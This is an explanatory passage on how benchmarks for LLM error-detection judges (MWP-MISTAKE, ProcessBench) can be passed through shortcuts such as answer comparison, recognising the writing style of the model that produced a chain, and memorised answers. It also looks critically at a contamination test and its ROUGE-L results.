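A judge that solves each problem itself and compares final answers will be right about every correctly labelled small-model chain, provided it can solve the problem. But when an altered chain still ends in the right answer, the judge's verdict counts as wrong. A strong solver using this method could therefore score higher on the small-model part of the dataset and lower on the altered part.

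Solving the problem isn't cheating. A tutor with an answer key does much the same, and for problems that the judge can solve, the verdicts are useful. But the skill won't carry over to problems that are too hard for the judge, which is where scalable oversight needs it. Two kinds of test make the shortcut less effective:

- Faulty chains with right answers, such as the 521 in ProcessBench. A judge that only compares answers accepts all of them.
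- Locating the first error. Knowing the answer reveals that something is wrong but rarely where, and the judges that Ling and colleagues tested gained almost nothing from seeing it.

MWP-MISTAKE's small-model part has neither. Its filter removes every chain with a right answer, and its labels cover the whole chain.

### Recognising the author

The correct chains come from people or GPT-4, not from the small models that wrote the incorrect ones. Combining the two sets to get a false alarm rate, as in the table above, gives the judge a second shortcut, because it could label every chain correctly just by recognizing whether a small model wrote it.

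The difference is easy to see in the Gerald problem. The original solution contains the sentence "He needs to save up $400 because 4 x 100 = 400" and ends with the answer 5. Phi-3's version contains the phrase "Gerald's total expenditure for baseball supplies" and ends with "####" where the answer should be. Mixtral's version ends the same way. A program that looked only for an equals sign followed by that marker could sort these chains without doing any arithmetic.

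A judge that has never seen the labels can't have learned that "####" indicates faulty reasoning. It may still treat clumsy writing as a sign of error, which would improve its score on this dataset. The risk is greater for detectors trained on such data, because they can learn to use any feature that predicts the label.

Using many generators helps only partly. ProcessBench has twelve, and all of them wrote both correct and faulty solutions, but in very different proportions. On GSM8K, 37 of the 41 solutions by Qwen2-1.5B are faulty, compared with 2 of the 23 by Qwen2.5-72B. Guessing the more common label for whichever model wrote the solution would be right on 274 of the 400 GSM8K items (69%), compared with 207 (52%) for always guessing "faulty".

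On Omni-MATH, by contrast, most solutions from every generator are faulty, so knowing which model wrote a solution wouldn't improve on always guessing "faulty". Zheng and colleagues also removed one visible clue to authorship by giving all the solutions uniform line breaks. And because ProcessBench requires the location of the error, recognising that a weak model wrote the solution isn't enough for full credit.

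The better remedy is to take correct and faulty responses from the same model on the same problem. Zhou and colleagues picked four right and four wrong responses, where possible, from each model's 64 attempts at a problem. Responses in such a group share a model and a problem, so a detector can't use either to infer which ones are wrong.

Singh and colleagues could have included right answers with little extra work, since they presumably got some while collecting 100 GSM8K failures from each small model. Alazraki and colleagues did keep their small models' right answers when they tested judges.

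Matching only works on problems that the generator sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so it excludes the hardest ones. When Zhou and colleagues had fewer than four right responses, they filled the group with wrong ones, which restores some of the imbalance. Right-answer chains may also contain mistakes, though ProcessBench suggests that few do on grade-school problems. Even with matching, a judge can still solve the problem and compare answers, because matching removes only the clues in the writing.

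### New chains for old problems

The small models' chains were new when Singh and colleagues posted the dataset, so no judge trained earlier could have memorised them. But the problems come from GSM8K and MATH, which were released in 2021, and a judge may have been trained on their questions and answers. If it has memorised that the answer to the Gerald problem is 5, it can reject Mixtral's chain without reading the steps or solving the problem.

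This is *contamination*, the presence of test material in a model's training data. Singh and colleagues looked for it with a guided-completion test, which they adapted from Golchin and Surdeanu:

1. Cut a chain in half and give the model the problem and the first half.
2. Ask for the second half in two ways. The guided prompt names the dataset and asks for the text exactly as it appears there. The general prompt only asks the model to finish the solution.
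3. Measure how closely each completion matches the real second half with ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap from 0 to 1.
4. Subtract the general score from the guided one. A large positive gap suggests that naming the dataset helped the model recall the text.

In one GSM8K problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The first half of the solution calculates that he sprints nine times and ends partway through the word "runs". The original solution continues with 9 × 60 = 540 metres. With the guided prompt, GPT-4o wrote a short line containing 60 × 9 = 540, which scored 0.79. With the general prompt, it wrote two longer sentences with the same result, which scored 0.30.

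Singh and colleagues say that GPT-4o reproduced the text exactly, but it swapped the two numbers and added "in a week". Both completions are correct. The large 0.49 gap arises mostly because one is terse, like GSM8K's own solutions, and the other is wordy. A model could learn that GSM8K solutions are terse without having memorised this one.

The small models' chains provide a useful check, because GPT-4o can't have memorised them and the gap there should be close to zero. These are GPT-4o's average gaps:

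| Source | Dataset's own chains | Small models' chains |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| MATH | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| MATHBENCH | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| JEEBENCH | 0.04 | 0.03 |

On the small models' MATH chains, the gap is 0.13, as large as the one taken as evidence of contamination on GSM8K. Something other than memory must therefore be able to produce a gap that large, most likely the change in style. Subtracting the gap on the new chains from the gap on the old ones gives a fairer estimate, 0.09 for GSM8K and 0.06 for MATH. These differences are still some evidence of memorised solutions, but much less than the raw gaps suggest.

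The small gaps on MATHBENCH and JEEBENCH are even less informative, although Singh and colleagues interpret them as evidence of low contamination on newer datasets. GPT-4 wrote the correct chains for both sources when the researchers built MWP-MISTAKE, so GPT-4o had no old text to recall. It could have seen every question and answer in training and still shown no gap.

They also argue that GPT-4o detects mistakes less well on the newer sources because it can't rely on memory there. On the small-model part, however, its detection score rose from 0.86 on GSM8K to 0.99 on the newer MATHBENCH and JEEBENCH. Memory may have helped it reach some final answers, but these detection scores are not evidence that it did.

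The guided-completion test checks for memorised solutions, but a judge could spot wrong chains by memorising only the final answer. A more direct test would be to change the numbers in a problem, work out the new answer, and have the small models attempt it again. A judge that relied on the old answer would then start rejecting correct chains, so the test would need to include correct chains to detect this.
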